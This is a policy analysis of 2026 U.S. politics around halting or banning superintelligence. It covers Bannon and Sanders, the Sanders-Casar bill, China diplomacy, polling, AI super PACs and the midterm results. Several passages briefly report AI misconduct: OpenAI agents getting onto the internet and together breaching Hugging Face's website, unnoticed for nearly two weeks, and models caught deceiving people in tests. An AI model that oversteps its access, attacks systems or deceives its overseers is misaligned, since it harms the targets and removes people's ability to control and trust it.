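Bannon's other main complaint is about the power of the people who run AI companies. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that he accuses them of wanting to "socialize all the risk", including through bailouts, and "keep all the upside". Sanders uses much the same language, saying that "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" must not decide humanity's future (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

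But anger at oligarchs does not have to lead to a halt. In June 2026 Sanders proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to finance a public wealth fund, which would give the public some of the gains without stopping any research. Strict liability rules would address another part of Bannon's complaint by making companies bear more of the risk. Someone who mainly resents the owners of AI companies might therefore be satisfied with step three on the scale of limits.

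### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, combined the concerns of the populist right and AI safety researchers. The signers "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

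The best-known conservative signers were Bannon and Glenn Beck, the broadcaster who founded Blaze Media. Other signers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Susan Rice, who was President Barack Obama's national security adviser. A short preamble lists dangers from economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity to human extinction, so a signer could support the ban without believing that AI is likely to kill everyone.

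The demand belongs at step six, well beyond what Republican governors and senators had asked for a few months earlier. But the statement is only a few sentences long and does not specify who would enforce the prohibition, how anyone would measure scientific consensus, or whether "public" means Americans or people everywhere. It also does not mention China or a treaty. Bannon could sign it without deciding whether he would accept an agreement with Beijing or committing himself to any particular bill.

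The institute is also behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which has broader aims. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) summarizes them as protecting human agency, avoiding concentrations of power and holding companies accountable. These aims suit Bannon's attacks on the technology industry, but they would also appeal to many Republicans who want child-safety rules or a right to sue and have never considered a halt. Agreeing with them is therefore weaker evidence of support for a halt than signing the 2025 statement.

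### The Pro-Human Assembly

Events in the summer of 2026 drew much more attention to the campaign. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and worked together to breach the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sanders's office says more than 1,000 agents took part and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. In September, several AI researchers warned publicly about losing control of advanced systems. Anthropic's Dario Amodei then published an essay promising to rein in development of the company's most advanced models. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed it.

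On September 15, the Future of Life Institute held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Speakers discussed automated weapons, bias against women and superintelligence, and two parents whose children had killed themselves described the children's harmful conversations with chatbots. Sanders said that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue. Bannon spoke next and said that Sanders had done "a great job of summarizing the risk", though he noted that they had "quite a different opinion" of Trump.

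Sanders and Bannon disagreed about what to do next. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Chinese President Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI, and he planned to introduce a bill banning superintelligence. Bannon wanted the United States to first "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party, and only then turn to domestic rules. He told the audience that China should get no chips, including from the black market, and "no free ride off American technology". *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, 2026), published that morning, described their proposals as "far apart".

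They also disagreed about who should act. Bannon preferred executive action by Trump because he expected legislation to be "enormously complicated" and slow. Congress's record supports him on speed. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic had an effect the same day, while the bipartisan AI bills of 2025 were still waiting for votes. A president already has the legal power to control exports, which is most of what a quarantine of China would require.

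Existing statutes probably do not give the president the power to ban building superintelligence inside the United States, and a later president could revoke a ban made by executive order. Bannon's approach also depends on the willingness of Trump, who had dismissed the danger the day before the assembly.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, published the text of their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

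According to a summary by Sanders and Casar, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying an AI system that matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The ban would also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the U.S. government. Unlike the 2025 statement, the bill sets no conditions for lifting the ban.

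Its first definition is much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence. The strongest models of late 2026 already match or beat people at many kinds of mental work, so a prosecutor could argue that the ban covers them. Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. Researchers have already caught models deceiving people in tests. The ban's reach would therefore depend largely on how regulators and courts interpreted these terms.

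The bill would also immediately pause work on less powerful "advanced" systems. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that these are systems trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Hawley's testing bill and the FRONTIER Act. By outside estimates, OpenAI passed that level with GPT-4 in 2023. Casar emphasized that the bill would not pause all AI and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

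The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise both the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

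These terms would give a president who opposed the ban considerable influence over the pause. The administration could staff the department quickly and write lenient rules. Congress could instead refuse to fund the department, which might leave the pause in place for years.

Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves the company. The government would also have to pursue international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

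Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, writes that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it faced "long odds" in a Republican Congress. When the bill came out, Roll Call named only Sanders and Casar as sponsors. A Republican who wanted to ban superintelligence could still dislike the bill's new department, its licenses or its low threshold for the pause, so the lack of a Republican cosponsor does not rule out some Republican support for a narrower ban.

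Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI declined to endorse the bill, although the danger of superintelligence is one of his group's main concerns. He said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking the danger seriously, but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Three weeks earlier, he had called for Trump and Xi to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal to end "the reckless competition". He and Bannon thus supported different parts of a halt, since Bannon had signed a call for a prohibition but opposed making a deal with China first.

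### Trump's "hoax" post and the companies' promises

On September 14, Trump responded to the calls for a slowdown in a post that called the idea of "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" "a HOAX" and compared it with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and promised that nobody would stop AI and data centers during his term.

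It is reasonable to question AI executives' motives, and Bannon has done so too, accusing them of trying to turn the crisis to their own advantage. But a company can exploit a real danger, so the executives' motives are weak evidence of whether their engineers can control a superintelligence. Trump concluded that the government should leave the industry alone, while Bannon wants it to take power away from the executives.

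House Speaker Mike Johnson took a position between them. On the day of the assembly, he said Congress might eventually need to impose guardrails, but he ruled out a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose the race".

Trump raised a different objection at the United Nations a week later. He opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". By then he was using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. In that sense, a ban on superintelligence sounds like a ban on every chatbot, which will make the campaign's demand harder to explain to his supporters.

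Several AI companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House on September 29. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but they created no new legal duty, and a company could withdraw if it found them too costly.

Sanders's office had listed earlier promises of this kind. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause if its technology outpaced its safeguards, and Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development in similar circumstances. His office argues that none of them took meaningful steps to back up these promises. That judgment is somewhat harsh on Anthropic after Amodei's essay, and Sanders himself called the September pledges to slow down "a start". But a company that keeps its promise may lose customers to one that does not, which is a good reason to want a law. Casar argued more simply that no other industry sets safety rules according to its own tolerance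 for risk.

### Bannon and a deal with China

Four positions from the autumn of 2026 show how differently people combined a ban at home with diplomacy abroad.

| Person | Ban on superintelligence | Agreement with China | Preferred means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | Yes, permanent | A treaty to pause advanced AI | Legislation and diplomacy |
| Bannon | Yes, under the 2025 statement | Cut China off first | Executive action |
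| Steinhauser | Wants something "more measured" | An enforceable deal to end the race | Talks between Trump and Xi |
| Trump | No | Narrow agreements only | Voluntary commitments |

There is a good argument for Bannon's order of steps. Republicans who oppose slowing down usually argue, as Johnson does, that China will win. If Chinese companies could not get advanced chips or copy American models, they would fall further behind, and Congress could then restrict American companies with much less fear of losing the lead. A quarantine would also not depend on the Chinese government keeping its word. An AI agreement could be harder to verify than limits on missiles, which inspectors can count. A government might be able to hide a training run in an ordinary data center, and a finished model is a file that someone can copy.

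A quarantine could also strengthen the American position in later talks, because China would have more reason to accept a halt if it had no realistic chance of winning the race. Bannon did not make this argument at the assembly, but it fits his proposal better than Sanders's comparison to Ronald Reagan does. Sanders urged Trump to follow Reagan, an "arch-conservative" who negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Reagan did so after a large military buildup and while Western countries were restricting technology exports to the Soviet bloc. A conservative could cite the same history to argue for cutting China off now and negotiating later.

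The plan has serious weaknesses, though. Bannon did not say how complete the quarantine would have to be before the United States turned to its own companies. Smugglers will always get some chips through, so opponents of regulation could insist on a complete quarantine first and postpone domestic rules forever. Chinese companies such as Huawei also make their own AI chips, and a stricter embargo would give them more reason to improve those chips. A total quarantine could also rule out the technical contacts the two countries would need to design inspections.

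Whether Bannon could support an international halt depends on why he distrusts Beijing. If he mainly fears cheating, good inspections might persuade him. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called in September for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". But Bannon has long treated the Chinese government as illegitimate. In 2020 he joined the exiled businessman Guo Wengui in proclaiming a "New Federal State of China", a movement to bring down the Communist Party. Inspections would not overcome that objection, because any treaty would mean accepting the party as a lasting partner.

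Trump has been more willing than Bannon to make agreements with Xi, but only on narrow subjects. Before their September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that at the White House, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted them. They agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

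Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This shows that Trump does not reject every AI agreement with Beijing, though this one would not limit how capable AI becomes.

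There is no sign that Bannon or Allen commented publicly on the November agreement. Bannon could accept it without abandoning his position, since a promise about military decisions gives China no chips or technology. A treaty to stop training more capable models would be much harder for him to accept, because the United States would have to give up something in return for China's promise.

### A national ban without an agreement

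Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. But American companies build the most capable models, so a ban in the United States alone would stop the projects most likely to reach superintelligence first. It might also slow foreign rivals, who learn from American research and would have fewer new American models to copy.

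But Chinese developers could keep improving their models and eventually pass the level at which the American companies had stopped. Some American researchers might also move abroad to continue their work. A national ban would therefore probably delay superintelligence rather than prevent it. The delay could still be valuable if researchers used it to learn how to control such systems, or if diplomats used it to negotiate an agreement.

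How good that bargain is depends on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. If nobody could, an American one would be as dangerous as a Chinese one, and giving up the lead would matter little compared with the time gained. If a careful developer could, then letting the Chinese government build it first might be the worst outcome. The 2025 statement reflects the fear that nobody could control it, while Bannon's demand for a quarantine mostly reflects the fear that China would build it first.

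Bannon could try to combine a ban at home with strict export controls. Sanders and Casar's bill also includes export controls and coordination with allies, so the two sides overlap most on this point. The United States and its allies control much of the equipment needed to make advanced chips, and they could refuse to supply any project trying to build superintelligence. They wouldn't need China to sign an agreement. This would come closer to an international halt than a national ban would, but the controls would have to become tighter every year as training methods improved.

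## Republican voters, campaign money and the 2026 elections

Many Republican voters agree with Bannon and Hawley. In recent polls, at least half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, and a small majority thought the government had done too little to regulate it. But few voters of any party ranked AI among their main concerns. In November 2026 Republicans lost control of both chambers of Congress. Critics and allies of the AI industry were both among those who lost their seats, so each wing of the party could cite the defeat as support for its position.

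### What Republican voters want

In a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 54 percent of Republicans said AI technology was developing too quickly in the United States, as did 76 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of all adults (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The poll ran from September 24 to 28, 2026. Trump had called the danger from AI a hoax ten days earlier.

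The margin of error was 2.9 points for the whole sample and must be larger for Republicans alone, so 54 percent might not reflect a true majority. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) described the same result as "only about half of Republicans".

An Economist/YouGov poll from the turn of June produced a higher figure, with 66 percent of Republicans saying AI was advancing too quickly, only five points fewer than Democrats (YouGov, 2026). Trump's attacks on a slowdown may have changed some Republican minds between June and September, but the comparison is weak evidence of a shift because the two pollsters recruited their samples and worded their questions differently.

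Other pollsters asked about government action. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65 percent of Americans thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* puts the figure at 53 percent among Republicans. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), 77 percent of Republican voters wanted to prioritize protecting the public interest.

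| Poll | Question | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Is AI developing too fast? | 54% | 76% |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | Is AI advancing too quickly? | 66% | 71% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Has the government done too little to regulate AI? | 53% | 77% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Should protecting the public interest come first? | 77% | 83% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Should the U.S. act independently of other countries on AI regulation? | About 60% | About 40% |

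The last question matters most for an international halt, and most Republicans preferred that the US act alone. But the pollsters asked about coordination in general, and a voter who dislikes it might still accept a treaty with good inspections. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of both parties considered it very important to keep AI under human control and protect workers, but Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with China.

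In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development of AI and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, although Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose rapid advancement. Mentioning the rivalry with China should have helped the case for speed. But Fox News did not ask whether voters would still favor caution if it meant accepting a Chinese lead, which is the choice Johnson and other opponents of a halt say the country faces.

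The same poll gives little sign that voters share the governors' attachment to state authority. Only 26 percent wanted state governments to oversee AI, while 28 percent chose the technology industry, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. But voters could pick only one answer, and someone who prefers Congress may not want it to cancel state laws before it has written its own.

These answers do not show support for mandatory testing or a ban on superintelligence, because a Republican who thinks AI is moving too fast may only want chatbots kept away from children. Kelly Opp, a Republican in New Mexico, told Ortutay and Sanders that AI could make people lazy and cause them to lose personal connections, but that "the speed doesn't really bother me".

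Support for data centers depends heavily on what the pollster says about cost. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37 percent would support a new data center in their area and 28 percent would oppose it. Support fell to 23 percent if the center added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 percent if it added $50. Gallup found much stronger opposition in May 2026, when seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community. These figures are for people of all parties. Politico's results suggest that a center would face much less opposition if it didn't raise anyone's bill.

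### How much AI affects their votes

A quarter of registered voters think AI is likely to drive humanity extinct but don't name it as one of their top two issues, Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Twenty-seven percent said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues.

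Several explanations are possible. People may doubt that politicians can do anything, or worry more about this month's rent than about a danger they think is decades away. Some may have told the pollster that extinction was likely without firmly believing it. Whatever the explanation, in the summer of 2026 a Republican senator had little reason to fear that voters would punish inaction on superintelligence.

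Neither party had won the public's trust on AI. NBC News polled 1,000 registered voters from February 27 to March 3, and 57 percent said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, according to The Washington Times (2026). Twenty percent said Republicans handled AI better and 19 percent said Democrats did, lower shares than either party got on any other issue in the poll. A third said neither party was good at it. Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster who worked on the survey, called the issue "up for grabs" in an NBC News story reprinted by The Greek Courier (2026).

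Republican loyalty on AI looks strong or weak depending on the choices a pollster offers. When Fox News (2026) asked in April which party would handle AI better, 84 percent of Republicans chose their own and 13 percent chose the Democrats. When AP-NORC also let people say they trusted neither party or both equally, only about half of Republicans chose their own party, and roughly three in ten said neither. Most dissatisfied Republicans therefore did not prefer the Democrats, but a Republican with a different policy might appeal to them.

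The industry also keeps some goodwill in the party. Gallup (2026) found that only 27 percent of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, but Republicans remain the most trusting group.

### The super PACs

AI companies and their investors spent heavily to influence who would write the rules for AI, mostly through super PACs. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate their spending with a candidate. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats during the 2026 cycle, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

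The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

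Each network has a Republican arm and a Democratic arm, so a Republican could take money from either side of the argument. By late October the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries. Of that, $21.3 million went into one Democratic primary in New York, over the candidacy of Alex Bores, a state legislator who had helped write the state's AI safety law. He lost to an opponent who also campaigned on AI safety. That left $29.4 million for all the other primaries in both parties.

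A third group, Alliance for a Better Future, supported Republicans in several Senate races. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes the group as conservative. The table shows the Republicans who received some of the larger sums, and one primary in which Public First spent less.

| Republican | Race | Group | Amount | Outcome in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
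| Darline Graham | South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future | $4.1 to $4.8 million | Lost |
| Mike Rogers | Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Just over $1 million | Lost |
| Rhett Marques | Alabama, 2nd House district | Public First, in the primary | $960,000 | Lost |
| Susan Collins | Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout | North Carolina, 1st House district | Leading the Future, in the primary | $509,000 | Lost |
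| Pete Ricketts | Nebraska, Senate | Public First, in the primary | $263,000 | Won |

Leading the Future also pledged $1.5 million to three candidates in House primaries in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, according to Fox News. All three districts were reliably Republican, so the primaries would probably decide who went to Congress. A network that helps someone win such a seat may gain a lasting ally for relatively little money.

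Both networks cut their spending after the primaries. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. White thinks these committees give to near-certain winners partly to buy or reward loyalty and partly to improve their record of wins. If so, the number of winners they backed is a poor measure of their influence.

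In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. That may be too harsh, since Leading the Future spent at least $8.1 million against Bores, who lost. But the network began with about $100 million, finished with just over $20 million, and did not show that voters would reward a candidate for supporting the industry.

### Florida, Utah and South Carolina

#### Florida's primary for governor

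The Republicans competing to succeed DeSantis disagreed about money from the AI industry. Leading the Future promised to spend $5 million supporting Representative Byron Donalds, whom Trump had endorsed. In March it gave $3 million to a Florida committee, which spent $2 million on advertisements for him, according to Suncoast Searchlight. Lieutenant Governor Jay Collins criticized Donalds for getting support from a pro-AI super PAC, PolitiFact reported.

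The advertisements promoted Trump's endorsement and did not mention AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump’s Governor Pick* (2026). Donalds's position on AI was unclear. His wife, a conservative activist, said Washington should "get out of the way" of AI companies, but Donalds supported DeSantis's view that states should protect children from AI.

Donalds won the nomination on August 18. With 90 percent of the vote counted, he had about 48 percent, Collins 25 percent and the businessman James Fishback 10 percent, according to Wheeler's *Byron Donalds Cruises To Victory In Fight To Succeed DeSantis*. The result suggests that Republican voters will forgive a candidate for taking AI money if he has Trump's support. It is much weaker evidence of their views on AI policy, because Donalds never asked them to choose between Trump and protections for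 children.

#### The defeat of Utah's Senate president

In Utah, anger over Stratos, a large data center project in Box Elder County, had a clearer effect. Stuart Adams, the president of the state Senate, also chaired the Military Installation Development Authority, which helped advance the project. On election night in June, FOX 13 reported that the lawyer Stephanie Hollist led him by 43 percent to 35, with 22 percent for a third candidate. Adams conceded. Two Box Elder County commissioners lost the same day, and KSL's *How a data center helped topple one of Utah's most powerful lawmakers* names the project as a factor in all three defeats.

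Republicans like Adams had argued that the country needed data centers for national security and to compete with China. That argument evidently did not satisfy voters living near the project. A commentator quoted by News From The States said Republicans were "completely lost on this issue". But only about 15,000 people had voted in Adams's race by election night, and Axios (2026) cautioned that results across Utah were more nuanced than a simple revolt against data centers.

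#### South Carolina's Senate race

Darline Graham took Lindsey Graham's Senate seat in 2026 after his death. AI money supported her through the Republican runoff and again in the general election. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and ran advertisements portraying her as Trump's puppet, more interested in promoting his data center than in lowering the cost of living.

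Andrews won a state where no Democrat had won a Senate election since 1998. Leading the Future spent more there than in any other competitive general election. Andrews could blame data centers for household bills and use the industry's donations to question Graham's independence. But Republicans also lost Senate seats in states with little or no AI money, so Graham might have lost even without that money.

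### The November results

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, as Miller reported in *Democrats win control of Congress in 2026 midterm elections* (2026). From January 2027, they and the two independents who caucus with them will hold 56 Senate seats, up from 47, and Republicans will hold 44. In the House, Democrats won at least 260 of the 435 seats and Republicans at least 173, with runoffs in two Louisiana districts due in early December.

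Among the Republicans who had taken a position on AI or data centers, the results followed no clear pattern.

| Republican | Position | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Susan Collins, Maine | Helped offer the amendment that removed the state-law moratorium | Lost her Senate seat |
| Roger Marshall, Kansas | Supported local data-center moratoriums | Lost his Senate seat |
| John Cornyn, Texas | Doubted the state-law moratorium, but also federal regulation | Lost the Senate primary |
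| Jon Husted, Ohio | Sponsored a mild bill on data centers' power costs | Lost his Senate seat |
| Ashley Moody, Florida | Showed interest in disclosure and incident reports | Won with about 51 percent |
| Greg Abbott, Texas | Paused new data centers before the election | Lost the governorship |
| Gabe Evans, Colorado | Urged quick action against state AI laws | Lost his House seat |
| Doug Fiefia, Utah | Wrote the AI bill that the White House opposed | Won a state Senate seat |

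Hawley, Blackburn, Paul and Johnson, the four Republicans who fought the state-law moratorium most openly, did not have Senate seats on the ballot. Of the nine Republican senators who had voiced doubts about it in 2025, only Collins and Cornyn faced voters in Senate races, and both lost. Neither race is a good test of whether skepticism about AI wins or loses votes, because Collins was the only Republican senator seeking reelection in a state Trump had lost in 2024, and Cornyn never made AI rules a cause.

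#### Did AI cost Republicans the election?

Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concluded that anger over data centers contributed to Democratic victories. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centers. In August, Trump posted that communities refusing data centers would end up "backwards and poor", which made it easier for Democrats to connect the issue with him.

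Newsweek also scored every member of Congress from skeptic to booster on AI, and found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost were boosters. That figure means little without the share of boosters among the House Republicans who won. Republicans in Congress scored well above Democrats on support for data centers, so in any bad year for the party many of the losers would be boosters. Newsweek also counted Husted as a booster, although it later gave his score as 3.2 out of 5 and described him as a leading Republican voice for checks on data centers. Marshall, whose score of 2.3 put him among the skeptics, also lost.

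The ballot measures are better evidence of what people thought about data centers, because voters decided the question directly. They rejected data centers in 40 of 41 measures that day. A project had probably already caused a dispute in the places that held these votes, so the results do not represent the whole country.

Others think the economy decided the election. Jason Williamson, the head of an AI start-up, told Newsweek that the midterms, like every election, were about the economy. Smith (2026) wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue in the campaign. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI, said the election was about "costs and corruption" and used data centers as an example of both. He argued that developers got tax breaks while voters paid more for electricity.

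Huynh's account fits the evidence best. Democrats won the national House vote by about 14 points and took nine Senate seats from Republicans, eight of them in states Trump had carried in 2024. AI alone can't explain a swing that large, and Trump was increasingly unpopular. Data centers probably made the cost of living a more effective issue in some places because voters could blame them for their electricity bills. Little in the results suggests that fear of superintelligence changed many votes.

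### What Republicans could conclude

Hawley responded to the losses within two weeks by calling for a national data-center moratorium. The polls give other Republicans some reason to support stricter rules, though not necessarily a moratorium. About half or more of Republican voters think AI is moving too fast, and neither party is trusted to handle it. Williamson thought "common sense legislation" on data centers could give Republicans a win they badly needed.

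Industry money is also less of a threat than it seemed in early 2026. Leading the Future has spent most of its initial funds, and the attacks on Graham showed that its support can become a liability. A Republican who wants stronger safeguards may get money from Public First, which supported Republicans in Alabama and Nebraska. But that money does not guarantee a win, since Marques lost.

Most of the popular causes would limit AI only mildly. Candidates who promise to protect children, make companies pay for power lines, or let a county refuse a data center don't have to ask voters to accept slower AI progress than China's. They would have to defend that slower progress if they supported a ban on superintelligence. A ban might also require an agreement with China, and most Republican voters would rather the United States act independently of other countries.

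Republicans also have good reasons to stay with the president. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and his endorsement helps a candidate more in a Republican primary than a position on AI does, as Donalds showed. The November losses probably strengthened his hold on the party in Congress, because most of the remaining Republicans face a bigger threat in the primary than in the general election. They may conclude that primary voters care more about loyalty to Trump than about AI.

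Trump has also left Republicans little room to present new limits on AI as part of his program. In September he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Roll Call. Several senators said their party did not discuss AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch the next day, although the heads of leading AI companies had just called for a slowdown. Republicans who wait can let the new Democratic majority write the first bill and then decide whether its terms are popular enough to support. Those who agree with Trump that regulation would give China the lead have another reason to oppose the bill, however popular it is.

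## Could opponents of preemption become supporters of a halt?

Several Republicans who fought preemption have since asked for limits on AI companies, but no Republican senator appears to have endorsed a ban on superintelligence or a halt. In the Senate that meets in January 2027, a bill will need at least four Republican votes to reach the 60 usually required, and at least eleven to override a veto. Child-safety rules could plausibly attract that many, but a halt could do so only if a large part of the party changed its mind about both AI and China.

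### The cases compared

| Case | Who acted | Demand on the scale of limits | Stated reason | Who helped or stopped them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate vote, July 2025 | Blackburn, Hawley, Paul, 17 governors | State authority | Children, artists, states' rights | Every Senate Democrat helped | The Senate removed the state-law moratorium, 99 to 1 |
| Defense bill and executive order, late 2025 | DeSantis, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Greene | State authority | The same, plus control over data centers | Democrats helped; Trump then acted without Congress | No ban in the bill, but an order against state AI laws |
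| Utah's HB 286, early 2026 | Fiefia | Disclosure and child safety | Children; distrust of technology firms | The White House opposed it | No floor vote |
| Florida's chatbot bill, spring 2026 | DeSantis | Disclosure and child safety | Children | The state Senate helped; Speaker Perez refused a vote | Failed twice |
| Florida's data-center law, May 2026 | DeSantis | Rules on cost, milder than a moratorium | Electricity bills | Both chambers helped | Became law |
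| Florida's suit against OpenAI, June 2026 | Uthmeier | Liability | Suicides, violence, false claims of safety | He needed no legislature | Pending |
| Hawley's testing bill, September 2025 | Hawley | Mandatory testing | Loss of control, security, jobs | Blumenthal helped; Republican leaders held no vote | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin | Outside audits and emergency orders | Catastrophic risk; one national rule | Three Democrats helped | In committee |
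| Texas permit pause, fall 2026 | Abbott | Data-center moratorium | Water and electricity | Trump criticized it | Ended after about eight weeks |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Bannon, Beck | Ban on superintelligence | Jobs, freedom, loss of control | AI researchers and some Democrats also signed | No law |

Republicans had the most success when they defended an existing power or used one they held. In 2025 the governors and senators only had to keep Congress from taking power away from the states. Uthmeier could sue OpenAI, and Abbott could stop permits, without asking a legislature. Fiefia and Hawley needed other Republicans to approve new legislation, and neither got a floor vote. DeSantis got a new law on data centers, but it deals mainly with electricity costs, and Trump also says data centers should pay their own way.

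The Republicans who asked for the strictest limits had the least power to impose them. Seventeen governors wanted Congress to leave state laws alone, but only one Republican senator has sponsored mandatory federal testing. Bannon and Beck, the best-known conservatives who want superintelligence banned, are broadcasters. Among the politicians, Greene came closest to voicing their fears when she warned of "skynet" in 2025, but she resigned from Congress in January 2026.

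Fiefia, Hawley and the Republican sponsors of the FRONTIER Act addressed loss of control in their bills, but chose disclosure, testing and audits as the remedy. If they believe those measures are enough, advocates of a halt would have to convince them that testers could miss what a superintelligence was hiding. If they only doubt that a stronger bill could pass, a change in public opinion might be enough to win their support.

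The three Republican sponsors of the FRONTIER Act also wanted preemption, so strong federal powers have support from Republicans on both sides of the preemption dispute.

### The case for a growing coalition

People who expect a coalition for a halt can point out that distrust of AI companies crosses party lines and that Republican demands have become stronger since 2025. Some populists already want to ban superintelligence, and politicians respond to alarming events. If this continues, each new incident should push more Republicans up the scale until a halt has a majority. Curi reports that Representative Greg Casar said at the Pro-Human Assembly in September that supporters were "closer than ever to breaking the dam on serious AI protections".

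Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 74 percent of Americans said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies and 91 percent wanted safety guardrails. But distrust can also lead people to oppose a law. When AI executives warn of catastrophe and ask for rules, people who distrust them may suspect that the rules will protect the companies. Sacks reacted this way in September.

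Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, drew a similar conclusion when Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to campaign for strong guardrails. Massie complained that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and finance the politicians who pass those laws. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it", he wrote, and he called for a president and cabinet who would break the pattern. Bannon also prefers presidential action to legislation, but a later president could undo a halt made that way.

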